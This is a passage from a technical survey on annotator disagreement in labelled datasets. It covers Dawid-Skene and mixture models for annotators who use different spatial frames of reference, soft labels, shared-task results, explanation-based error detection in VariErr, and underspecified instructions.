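| 25 | left | right | left |

The majority label is always the viewer's answer. By that label, the seven are correct on all 100 items and the three are each correct on 50. Of the 50 items with the majority label "right", each of the three labelled 25 "right" and 25 "left". They split the 50 items with the majority label "left" the same way, so every entry in their error tables is 50 percent.

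We can see what happens next by giving each annotator a single accuracy $p_j$, a simplification that Ibrahim and colleagues call the one-coin model. With two equally common answers, the model amounts to a weighted vote in which annotator $j$ has the weight

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

Each of the three annotators has weight $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Only the seven now count, so the estimated labels stay the same and the procedure stops. Someone who tossed a coin for every item would, on average, get the same accuracy and weight as the three careful annotators.

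The table of answers clearly shows that the three annotators are not tossing coins. They all agree on all 100 items, whereas three coin-tossers would all agree on only about a quarter of them. The model can't use this evidence because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

The procedure could also reach the opposite result. If we start it from the car-frame labels, the three annotators match them every time, the seven match them half the time, and the procedure stops there. EM guarantees only a solution that small changes can't improve, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. The viewer-frame solution fits better, giving the table a probability of $2^{-400}$ compared with $2^{-800}$, but only because more annotators used that frame. If seven annotators had used the car's frame and three the viewer's, the car-frame solution would fit better, even though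 the pictures were the same.

An estimated accuracy of 100 percent also gives each of the seven an infinite weight. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom plausible. Their software avoids this by starting with about eight imaginary ratings for each true label, 60 percent of them correct. If we add those to the counts in the example, the estimated accuracy becomes 94 percent for the seven and 51 percent for the three, with weights of 2.84 and 0.06. Each of the seven would still count about 50 times as much as each of the three.

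Allowing for difficult items doesn't solve the problem either. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gives each annotator an ability $\alpha_j$ and each item an easiness $\beta_i$, and sets the chance of a correct answer at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i})$. As an item gets harder, $\beta_i$ approaches zero and everyone's accuracy approaches 50 percent. But on the conflicting items, the three are always "wrong" and the seven are always right.

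Medical researchers noticed long ago that a low estimate of an annotator's accuracy can have another explanation. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had checked the X-rays for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The second reader alone saw it in 59 men, the first alone in 23 and the third alone in 21. The model put the second reader's false-positive rate at 3.5 percent and the others' at about 1 percent. The labels fitted more than one explanation. Walter and Irwig concluded that the second reader was either less accurate or using different diagnostic strategies, and added that the first and third readers might share errors.

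### Giving each annotator a hidden frame

In a spatial test we can compute what each frame would answer, so we can make the annotator's frame the hidden quantity instead of the item's true label. Let $v_i$ be the viewer's answer to item $i$ and $o_i$ the answer in the car's frame. A proportion $w$ of annotators use the viewer's frame, and everyone gives their own frame's answer with probability $q$. The probability of all of annotator $j$'s answers is then

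$$P(y_j) = w\,q^{V_j}(1-q)^{n-V_j} + (1-w)\,q^{O_j}(1-q)^{n-O_j},$$

where $V_j$ and $O_j$ are the numbers of the annotator's $n$ answers that match $v_i$ and $o_i$. This is a mixture model, since it treats the annotators as a mixture of two kinds of people without knowing who belongs to which.

EM can fit this model too. In the example, we start with $w = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$. Each of the seven annotators matches the viewer's answers on all 100 items and the car's on 50, so that annotator's answers are $0.9^{100}/(0.9^{50} \times 0.1^{50}) = 9^{50}$ times as probable under the viewer's frame as under the car's. That number has 48 digits, so the annotator's frame is practically certain. The same calculation puts each of the other three in the car's frame.

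We then update the two parameters. Seven of the ten annotators use the viewer's frame, so $w = 0.7$. All 1,000 answers match their annotator's frame, so $q = 1$, or just below 1 if we add a few imaginary errors. Another round of updates doesn't change these values. Under the model, all ten annotators are now accurate, and three of them use a different frame.

The frame could also change from answer to answer. In that version, every answer has its own hidden frame:

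$$P(y_{ij}) = w\,P(y_{ij}\mid v_i) + (1-w)\,P(y_{ij}\mid o_i).$$

The next table compares four kinds of annotator. Here $q$ stays at 0.9, and the version that chooses a frame afresh is equally likely to choose either one. The frame-mixer correctly answers every item on which the frames agree, and uses each frame on half of the items on which they conflict. The coin-tosser matches each frame on exactly 50 items. The last four columns give the base-10 logarithm of the probability of the annotator's 100 answers. The number closest to zero marks the best explanation, and a difference of one means a factor of ten in probability.

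| Annotator | Accuracy against majority label | Viewer's frame | Car's frame | New frame for each answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | 100% | −4.6 | −52.3 | −17.3 | −30.1 |
| One of the three | 50% | −52.3 | −4.6 | −17.3 | −30.1 |
| Frame-mixer | 75% | −28.4 | −28.4 | −17.3 | −30.1 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | −52.3 | −52.3 | −41.2 | −30.1 |

The mixture easily separates the coin-tosser from one of the three, which accuracy against the majority label can't do. It also attributes few errors to differences in frame. On items where the frames conflict, each of the coin-tosser's answers is true in some frame, but the coin-tosser also makes mistakes on items where the frames agree, so guessing is still by far the best explanation.

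Real annotators probably fall between the fixed and changing versions. In Liu and colleagues' captions, the object's frame was more common when the caption mentioned a person, so a more realistic model would let $w$ depend on the reference object as well as the annotator. This would require estimating more quantities.

### What soft labels lose

A soft label keeps the distribution of answers. In the example it is 100 percent for one answer on the agreeing items and 70/30 on the conflicting ones. To train a model on soft labels, developers typically minimize the cross-entropy

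$$L = -\sum_i \sum_y s_i(y)\,\log p(y \mid x_i),$$

where $s_i(y)$ is the proportion of annotators who gave answer $y$ and $p(y \mid x_i)$ is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal on every item.

Soft labels preserve the disagreement that majority vote discards, but they don't record who gave which answers. A model can match every soft label exactly by giving the viewer's answer with probability 0.7 on each conflicting item, choosing independently each time. Its chance of giving the viewer's answer on all 50 conflicting items is $0.7^{50}$, or about two in 100 million, and its chance of giving the car's answer on all of them is far smaller. Every annotator in the example used one frame throughout, so the model reproduces the split on every item but almost certainly agrees with none of the ten people across all 50.

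The changing-frame mixture has the same weakness. With $w = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, it predicts a 70/30 split on each conflicting item. The fixed-frame mixture gives the ten annotators' answers a probability of $0.7^7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.002$, because each person chooses a frame once. Under the changing-frame mixture, the probability is that number to the fiftieth power, because each person has to make the same choice on all 50 conflicting items.

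The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition in which teams build systems for the same datasets and are scored on both kinds of information. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which one task was to predict soft labels and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. For items with two possible labels, the organizers scored soft labels by the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual proportions, and individual answers by the proportion predicted wrongly. Three imaginary systems would score as follows on the ten annotators.

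| System | Average distance from soft labels | Individual answers predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer's answer for everyone | 0.30 | 15% |
| New 70/30 draw for every answer | 0 | 21% |
| Each annotator's own frame | 0 | 0% |

The random system ties for first place on soft labels but comes last on individual answers, where a system that always gave the majority answer would beat it. A soft-label score therefore can't show that a model has learned any of the readings people use.

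Fifteen teams took part in the competition, which used datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. The three best systems predicted individual annotators' answers first and calculated soft labels from those predictions. Individuals were much harder to predict in some datasets than in others. The irony data had 506 annotators, and the winning system got 28.9 percent of their answers wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the inference data, which the same four people labelled, the best error score was 12.4 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for the baseline. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which probably made prediction easier.

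### Separate outputs for annotators and groups

One way to predict each annotator's labels is to give each annotator a separate output. According to *Beyond Consensus*, such models turn the input $x_i$ into a shared representation $h_i = f(x_i)$ and add one small predictor $p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i)$ per person. In the example, seven outputs would learn the viewer's frame and three would learn the car's, while all ten would share what the model had learned about finding cars and balls. Another design represents each annotator by a vector $e_j$ and predicts the answer from $h_i$ and $e_j$ together. This works better when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items.

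Neither design needs a list of possible frames, which helps when nobody can write one. But an output trained to imitate a person will also imitate that person's mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, and a model shouldn't learn those slips as a point of view. The competition's results also don't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

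*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) combines separate readings with Dawid and Skene's idea that annotators make errors. Its model gives each item one hidden label per group of annotators. Annotator $j$ gives their group's label with probability $\theta_j$, called competence, and otherwise answers according to fixed habits unrelated to the item. If the model were given the two groups, one of seven annotators and one of three, it could recover both sets of answers and estimate high competence for all ten people.

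Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 two-choice items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related methods recovered steadily fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one truth per item.

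Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. In another simulation, NUTMEG recovered 92 percent of the minority's answers from five labels per item when the minority made up 30 percent of the annotators. At 10 percent, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well. This is partly because, with random assignment, an item with five labels has about a 59 percent chance ($0.9^5$) of having none from a 10 percent minority.

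NUTMEG also needs each annotator's group as input. In their tests on real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by demographic traits such as gender, age, race and education, but these may be poor predictors of whether someone uses the viewer's left or the car's. In the shared task, the winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers improved predictions a lot, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. For spatial language, an annotator's native language might be informative, since Tamil and Hausa speakers favour different projections from English speakers.

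### When labels alone reveal a frame

A test builder who has no coordinates and no information about the annotators can sometimes still recover the groups. We can code "right" as +1 and "left" as −1, multiply two annotators' answers to each item, and average the products. In the example, the average is 1 for any two people who use the same frame and 0 for any two who use different frames, so grouping the annotators by these averages separates the seven from the three.

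Now suppose that each person slips on a proportion $\epsilon$ of items and that the frames conflict on a proportion $c$. The expected averages are

$$(1-2\epsilon)^2 \text{ within a frame and } (1-2\epsilon)^2(1-2c) \text{ across frames.}$$

With 10 percent slips and half the items conflicting, these are 0.64 and 0, which are easy to tell apart. With only 2 percent of items conflicting, they are 0.64 and 0.61. The average for two people over 100 items has a typical sampling error of about 0.08, so a difference of 0.03 would not reveal the groups.

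Each annotator also has to label several of the conflicting items. If each labels only one, 70 percent will give the viewer's answer either if 70 percent of annotators always use the viewer's frame or if every annotator chooses a frame anew for each item, with a 70 percent chance of choosing the viewer's. If each labels two, 42 percent will switch frames between items in the second case and none will in the first. Crowdsourced datasets that spread a few labels over many workers can therefore hide this difference, which the same number of labels from fewer workers would show.

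Two-choice items on which the frames conflict can't distinguish a person who uses the car's frame from one who always confuses left with right, so items on which the frames agree are also needed. In the changing-frame model, the agreeing items also help separate a choice of frame from a slip. If 70 percent of answers on the conflicting items are the viewer's, this could come from choosing the viewer's frame 70 percent of the time with no slips, or 75 percent of the time with slips in 10 percent of answers. Only the second would produce errors on the agreeing items.

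To find when the Dawid-Skene model can recover error rates, Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns in the model with the number of independent numbers in the data. With $R$ observers and a yes/no question, the model has $2R + 1$ unknowns and the data supply $2^R - 1$ independent numbers, so at least three observers are needed. With exactly three, as with the X-rays, there are seven of each, which leaves none to check the model's assumptions. A fourth observer leaves six spare numbers for this check.

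Ibrahim and colleagues add that at least three annotators must label enough of the same items, and that their error tables must be non-singular, which for two choices means that the two rows must differ. The rows are identical for the three car-frame annotators. The guarantees also require independent errors, and these annotators' errors aren't independent. Ibrahim and colleagues also review an extension that first groups annotators with related answers and gives each group its own hidden label. In the example, the two hidden labels would be the two frames' answers, which is what we want. But the method then combines them into one true label, and with only two groups, it has no good basis for deciding which is right.

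Even when a model groups annotators perfectly, the grouping doesn't show why they differ. The labels might show that three people answer differently from the other seven, but not that the three are thinking of the driver's side. To establish that, someone has to compare their answers with the coordinates or ask them.

### Item, labeller and occasion

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* borrows an approach from psychology and survey research, where people have long tried to separate a true answer from the errors in reporting it. In its basic version, the chance that a label is wrong depends on three things: the difficulty of the item, lasting tendencies of the labeller, and the occasion, which covers passing influences such as tiredness. A fuller version lets the true answer itself differ between people:

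$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_i + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the shared interpretation of item $i$ and $\delta_{ij}$ is labeller $j$'s stable departure from it.

The basic version can fit the ten-annotator example perfectly and still give the wrong explanation. If we take the majority labels as the truth, it can treat the three as weak labellers and the conflicting items as hard, with errors only when a weak labeller gets a hard item. The scores cast doubt on this explanation, because a person who found the 50 conflicting items hard would get about 25 right by guessing, but each of the three gets none right. Having the annotators label the items again on another day would also help, because slips would often disappear and the effect of a fixed frame would not. With one label per person per item, the data can't separate $\delta_{ij}$ from the effect of the occasion.

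The paper applies its models to VariErr, a set of 500 items in which four people judged whether one statement follows from another and later reviewed the labels. When departures from the consensus label counted as errors, error rates varied more between items than between labellers, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. Error rates varied far more between labellers than between items, at 1.19 and 0.05, when the errors were labels that people had given and later rejected themselves, so the item hardly affected whether people rejected their own labels.

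To decide between one shared truth and several individual ones, the paper then modelled whether each person accepted each label on review. It treats large differences between items as evidence of a shared truth, and large differences between labellers, and between particular pairs of labeller and reviewer, as evidence of individual truths. The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 1.16 for reviewers.

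The paper concludes that individual truths describe the data better, but its figures support a more mixed conclusion. Items varied about four times as much as pairs, and the large variation between reviewers could simply mean that some people are stricter than others. There were only 16 pairs, and in four of them a person reviewed their own labels, so some of the variation between pairs may come from people approving their own work. The paper treats the pattern as evidence of differing interpretations, not proof, since two people may also agree because they rely on the same shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that the two statements share.

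### Whether to keep the disagreement

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for keeping annotators' disagreement, a position known as perspectivism. It argues that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may know more about the subject than the others, and then the average is less reliable than that annotator's answers. Majority vote systematically removes minority answers, so collecting more labels from the same mixture of people doesn't bring them back. The majority labels and estimated accuracies in the ten-annotator example would be the same with 700 and 300 annotators.

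Fleisig and colleagues also argue that real disagreement extends beyond matters of taste. They mention annotators who disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird", and Venezuelan workers whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different sets of objects from their English translations. These cases resemble a difference in frame, since people can see the same thing and still apply the words differently.

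Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object to treating every answer as valid. They argue that all labelling contains some noise, so a dataset that keeps every answer also keeps the noise. They would resolve disagreement in tasks with observable answers, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, and preserve it in tasks that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Image classification falls between these, because some pictures can remain ambiguous even when the guidelines define the task well.

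The evidence from training supports parts of both positions. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different groups would rate politeness. Models trained on raw individual labels did worse than those trained on NUTMEG's cleaned group labels. Even majority vote often helped by removing noise, and keeping group differences improved predictions further. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, perhaps because people's disagreements had little to do with their demographic group.

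Frames of reference don't fit neatly on Kraus and Kroll's scale from observable facts to personal beliefs. "Which side of the car is the ball on?" has two answers, and each is as observable as a word count once we know the frame. Clearer guidelines would remove the disagreement, so by Kraus and Kroll's account it is noise. Treating it as noise suits a developer who only wants to measure whether a model can locate objects. But a developer who wants a household robot to follow ordinary requests needs to know that three people in ten mean the car's own left or right.

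Researchers who keep annotators' disagreements must still decide which ones to take seriously. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that perspectivist work needs new ways to check quality, since agreement between annotators can no longer serve as the test. They suggest including control items on which no reasonable person could disagree. In a spatial test, the items that have the same answer in every frame of reference can serve this purpose, and they would quickly expose an annotator who answers at random.

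These models wouldn't expose a mistake that several people share and that affects only some items. If three annotators had misread the guidelines and thought they should reverse left and right whenever a car's headlights were visible, their answers in the example would be identical to those of people using the car's frame. A mixture model would put them all in the same group and estimate their accuracy at 100 percent. The annotators who misread the guidelines would probably withdraw those labels once someone pointed out the misunderstanding, whereas people who had meant the driver's left would not, but the answers don't record that difference.

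## Using reasons and second looks to find annotation errors

Suppose four people label a picture of the ball and the car, and three choose "right" while one chooses "left". The fourth person may have clicked the wrong button or may have meant the driver's left. If each person mislabels one picture in ten by accident, about 29 percent of pictures will split three to one. If nobody makes such mistakes but one person in ten uses the car's frame, and different people label each picture, the same share of the pictures on which the frames conflict will split this way. The fourth person may even be the only one who is correct, if the ball is easy to overlook.

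Methods like Dawid and Skene's use each person's other labels to interpret a disagreement between annotators. Researchers can also collect evidence about the disputed label itself by asking why the annotator chose it, having the annotator or other people review it later, or having the annotator mark the part of the item that decided it. Liu and colleagues had none of this evidence, so they had to rely on their own reading to judge that about 30 of 100 disputed spatial captions contained annotation errors.

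### Label, explain, review

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents VariErr, a dataset of labels, reasons and reviews for 500 items. Each item has two statements, and annotators decide whether, if the first is true, the second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The items came from an older dataset, for which they had been chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

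In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw every explanation for each item, including their own, with the names removed. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know", which produced 7,732 judgments.

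Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it approved their own explanation for it. In one item, the first statement is that newspaper preprints may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation, in brief | Writer's later judgment | Other three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (two people) | The text gives only the lowest price | yes | all yes |
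| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | two yes, one no |
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | no | all no |

By this rule, both "entailment" and "contradiction" are errors. Nobody defended "entailment" in the second round, but two people still found "contradiction" reasonable after its writer had given it up. The writer changed their mind, but a permitted reading may still support the label.

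For 153 of the explanations for "neutral", the writer, a majority of the other annotators, or both withheld approval. In 92 of these cases, the writer approved but most of the others didn't. The rule keeps a label as long as the writer stands by it, which protects minority readings from being outvoted but also preserves mistakes that the writer doesn't notice.

People can also reject an explanation without rejecting the label. On another item, all four annotators chose "contradiction", but one later answered "I don't know" about their own explanation, which covered only half of what the second statement said. The label was kept because the other three approved their own explanations.

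Overall, the writers approved 89 percent of their own explanations. If we count each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels were errors, and the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 without them. Much of the disagreement therefore remained. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also describe 188 of the 500 items as self-identified errors. That must be a looser count, because 129 labels can't belong to 188 items.)

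The result also depends on how self-critical the annotators are. In the model that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* fitted to these data, a typical annotator withdraws about 7 percent of their labels. An annotator one standard deviation stricter withdraws about 21 percent, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient withdraws about 2 percent. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they mean that a lenient annotator's errors can easily be mistaken for valid interpretations.

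### Detecting the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how near the top the real errors are, and a random order scores about 15 percent.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
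| Datamaps | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes among 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small model on the labels and flags those the model gives a low probability during training. GPT-4 judged how well each explanation supported its label. Since Datamaps didn't use the explanations, the comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-4's lead came from having them. The best result, 50.4 percent, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and using Datamaps to break ties.

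Vote counts helped, because two people rarely make the same mistake. But more than half of the top 100 labels were false alarms under every method in the table. Most of GPT-4's false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one valid label, so deleting its top 100 would have removed at least 43 of these valid labels along with 46 errors.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the human explanations with ones that language models wrote and then scored. Their best system, based on Llama-3.3-70B, reached an average precision of 26.8 percent. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 31.3 percent, because GPT-4 scored explanations written by the people who had chosen the labels. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

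Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models on the human labels, with and without the 129 errors, to predict how 100 crowd workers would divide on other items. Removing the errors made the predictions worse. For BERT, one of the two models, the divergence from the crowd's answers rose from 0.170 to 0.251, where 0 is a perfect match. Perhaps many crowd workers shared some of the readings behind the removed labels. Another possible explanation is that the training method gave equal probability to each label left on an item. If only one label was left, it got a probability of 100 percent, which would have taught the model to be overconfident.

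### Marking the evidence

Highlighting words takes less effort than writing a reason. HateXplain is a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal, with the words that justified each worker's choice marked. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined posts on which the workers split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". If two workers marked the sets of words $A$ and $B$, their overlap is

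$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 if they marked exactly the same words and 0 if they had none in common.

The words marked by pairs of workers who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.770). Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed about the label. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that careless readers would have marked different words, so these workers probably disagreed about where hate speech begins.

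This is good evidence that a worker didn't overlook part of the post, but weak evidence against other kinds of error. A worker who clicks the wrong label by accident or misunderstands the definition of hate speech can still mark the right words. If a post contains one obvious slur, most people will mark it however they label the post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a two-to-one split could still come from one person's misreading.

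Highlights would be even less useful for the ball and the car. Someone using the viewer's frame, someone using the car's, and someone who confuses left with right would probably all highlight the same two objects. An explanation such as "from the driver's seat" would be more useful for distinguishing them.

### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

A second look can be informative even when annotators give no reason for their labels. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34.1 percent. Later sessions included 96 comments from earlier batches, and annotators gave these the same label as before 93.4 percent of the time on average.

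We can use these figures to estimate how much of the disagreement came from slips. When three people split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two annotators disagreed on about

$$0.341 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.227$$

of the comments. An annotator disagreed with their own earlier label only 6.6 percent of the time. If the annotators had the same settled opinion of every comment and differed only through passing slips, two people would disagree about as often as one person does on two occasions. Slips would then account for less than a third of the disagreement, provided that the repeated comments were typical and the annotators didn't simply remember their answers.

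The rest is stable but could come from misunderstood guidelines. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked for this with 450 hidden comments whose labels followed clearly from the guidelines, and the annotators got 98.3 percent right on average. That makes a gross misunderstanding unlikely, though the annotators may still have misapplied the guidelines to difficult comments.

### When nearly everyone misses the error

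Review by other people can also show that the majority was wrong. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students, AI researchers and GPT-5 first checked the answers section by section for factual errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the first annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of the 834 sections.

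| Final verdict by | Errors caught by one first annotator | Errors caught by GPT-5 | GPT-5's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 21% | 71% | 90% |
| Fact-checkers | 20% | 80% | 90% |

The first annotators found only six errors in the sections where they all agreed. GPT-5 flagged five of these, but it also flagged so many other sections that only 2 percent of its flags matched the annotators' labels. It would have looked useless without the review, which showed that most of its apparent false alarms were real errors the annotators had missed.

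Two features of the design make the first annotators look worse than they were. First, GPT-5's flags helped decide which sections the reviewers saw, which favours GPT-5. New runs whose flags played no part in that selection still found far more errors than one annotator did. Second, the reviewers counted some bad citations and missing information as errors, but the first annotators were told not to check references, so some of the "missed" errors reflect a difference in the task.

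The reviewers didn't always agree either. Two medical experts judging the same section gave different verdicts 19 percent of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 33 percent of the time. Cecil and Freedman say their design can't separate simple mistakes from true disagreement. Another round of review might separate them if it asked the reviewers who differed to explain why.

### How much disagreement explains a model's errors

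Bazaid and Zubiaga compared model errors on comments that annotators disagreed about with errors on comments they labelled unanimously. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models trained on the majority labels were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of the contested comments and 9 to 23 percent of the unanimous ones. On a contested comment, a randomly chosen annotator differs from the majority label one time in three, so the models differed from it about as often as people did. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that many of these errors coincide with genuine disagreement.

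With only two labels, however, every wrong answer on a contested comment agrees with the outvoted annotator, even if the model is guessing. Agreement with one person across many comments would be better evidence of a shared reading. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83 to 85 percent of the time with the two annotators who called more than half of the comments sexist, and 73 percent of the time with the other annotator, who called about a third of them sexist. But the model could agree more with the first two only because it often answers "sexist".

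Disagreement among annotators can't explain the model's errors on comments they all labelled the same way. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called sexist but both smaller models classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those "not sexist". Other readers might well call such advice sexist, but someone would have to show that they do and that their reading fits the definition of sexism in the model's prompt.

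The proportion of disputed items also matters. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a support request. A second labeller disagreed with the gold label on 37 of the 1,065 test items. Laya was wrong on 39.9 percent of those, much like the models on the contested Arabic comments, and on 12.2 percent of the rest. But because so few items were disputed, they accounted for only about 15 of Laya's 140 errors, or 11 percent. The rest were plain errors on items where both labellers agreed.

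Even 11 percent overstates how many of Laya's errors the disputes explain, because at its usual error rate the model would have missed four or five of the 37 disputed items anyway. Accepting either labeller's answer raised its accuracy only from 86.9 to 88.0 percent. By contrast, if a third of the items were contested, as in the Arabic data, a model with error rates of 40 percent on those items and 15 percent on the rest would make more than half of its errors on the contested items.

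Khan and Misri's figure may not carry over to human labels. Language models wrote all the messages and supplied both sets of labels. A screening step also discarded any message that got a different answer on a second reading, which probably removed many of the ambiguous ones. Two language models can also agree on a wrong label, in which case some of the "plain errors" would be mistakes in the answer key.

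### Reasons made up afterwards

A stated reason is useful only if it has something to do with why the person chose the label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators explain their own labels as they chose them, because explanations added later may not give the original annotators' reasons. This helps, but a person who picks "contradiction" by mistake still has to write a reason for it. A few months later, the annotators did not approve 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, so people can write reasons that later fail to convince them.

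Language models easily produce reasons for several labels on the same item. Zuo and colleagues asked four models to explain every possible label for each item, but let them decline any label they couldn't reasonably justify. Three of the models explained all three labels on practically every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per item. The four human annotators together had explained an average of 1.76. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses the human explanations to generate reasoning in the style of a particular annotator, so a reason that sounds like a certain person may not be theirs.

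How much a reason should persuade us depends on how easily someone without the reading could have produced it. Let $r$ be the probability that a person who really has the reading gives a fitting reason, and $s$ the probability that a person who slipped gives one. Then

$$\text{odds of a reading after the reason} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{s}.$$

Suppose a reading and a slip are equally likely at first, and $r$ is 0.95. If only one slip in ten comes with a fitting reason ($s$ = 0.1), such a reason raises the probability of a real reading from 50 to 90 percent. If eight slips in ten come with one ($s$ = 0.8), the probability rises only to 54 percent. For a model that can justify every label, $r$ and $s$ are nearly equal, so a fitting reason barely changes the probability.

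Showing a reviewer competing reasons makes a weak one easier to reject. Zuo and colleagues' models gave their own explanations average scores of 0.71 to 0.85 out of 1 when scoring each one alone, but only 0.50 to 0.73 when shown all their explanations for an item together. Even then, Llama-3.3-70B accepted explanations for 2.38 labels per item, compared with 1.50 for the human annotators after their own review.

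Other people's reasons can sway human reviewers too. Some of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts saw no error in a section until they read a comment alleging one. The comment may have pointed out something they had missed, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling comment can also be wrong. Reviewers should therefore record a verdict before reading anyone's reasons, as these experts did, so that researchers can see which verdicts the reasons changed.

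A reason is harder to make up if it affects what the answers to other questions should be, as a choice of frame does. If someone who says "I meant the driver's left" has already labelled a picture with the car facing the other way, a researcher can check whether that label fits the reason, and the person can no longer change it. A researcher can ask a model the related questions in a separate session, where it can't see the reason it gave. The same check works for the newspaper item. Someone who says that the text gives only the lowest price should also choose "neutral" for other items that give only a lowest price. But a researcher has to find or write those items first, whereas the ball and car example only requires turning the car round.

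## Instructions that leave the reading open

Annotators' reasons help to interpret a label after it has been assigned, but a system given an instruction can often ask what the person means before it acts, because the person is still there to answer. An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that affects which response is correct. Whether the system should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and how serious a wrong guess would be.

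### What an instruction can leave open

An instruction may contain an ambiguous word. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, the user wants a program to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting them and, if so, in which order. The older CodeLlama-70B sorted them by ID in ascending order without asking.

Sometimes every word is clear but a detail is missing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question about the size of a company's operating loss carryforward. The table has figures for both 2018 and 2019, but the question doesn't mention a year.

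Conventions can also conflict. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a test for robotics, defines "left" from the camera's viewpoint in questions about a single image. In questions about several images from a rotating robot, "left" means the robot's left when it faces forward. If the robot turned right before taking a picture, an object in the left half of that picture can count as being on the robot's right. The prompts therefore state which convention applies.

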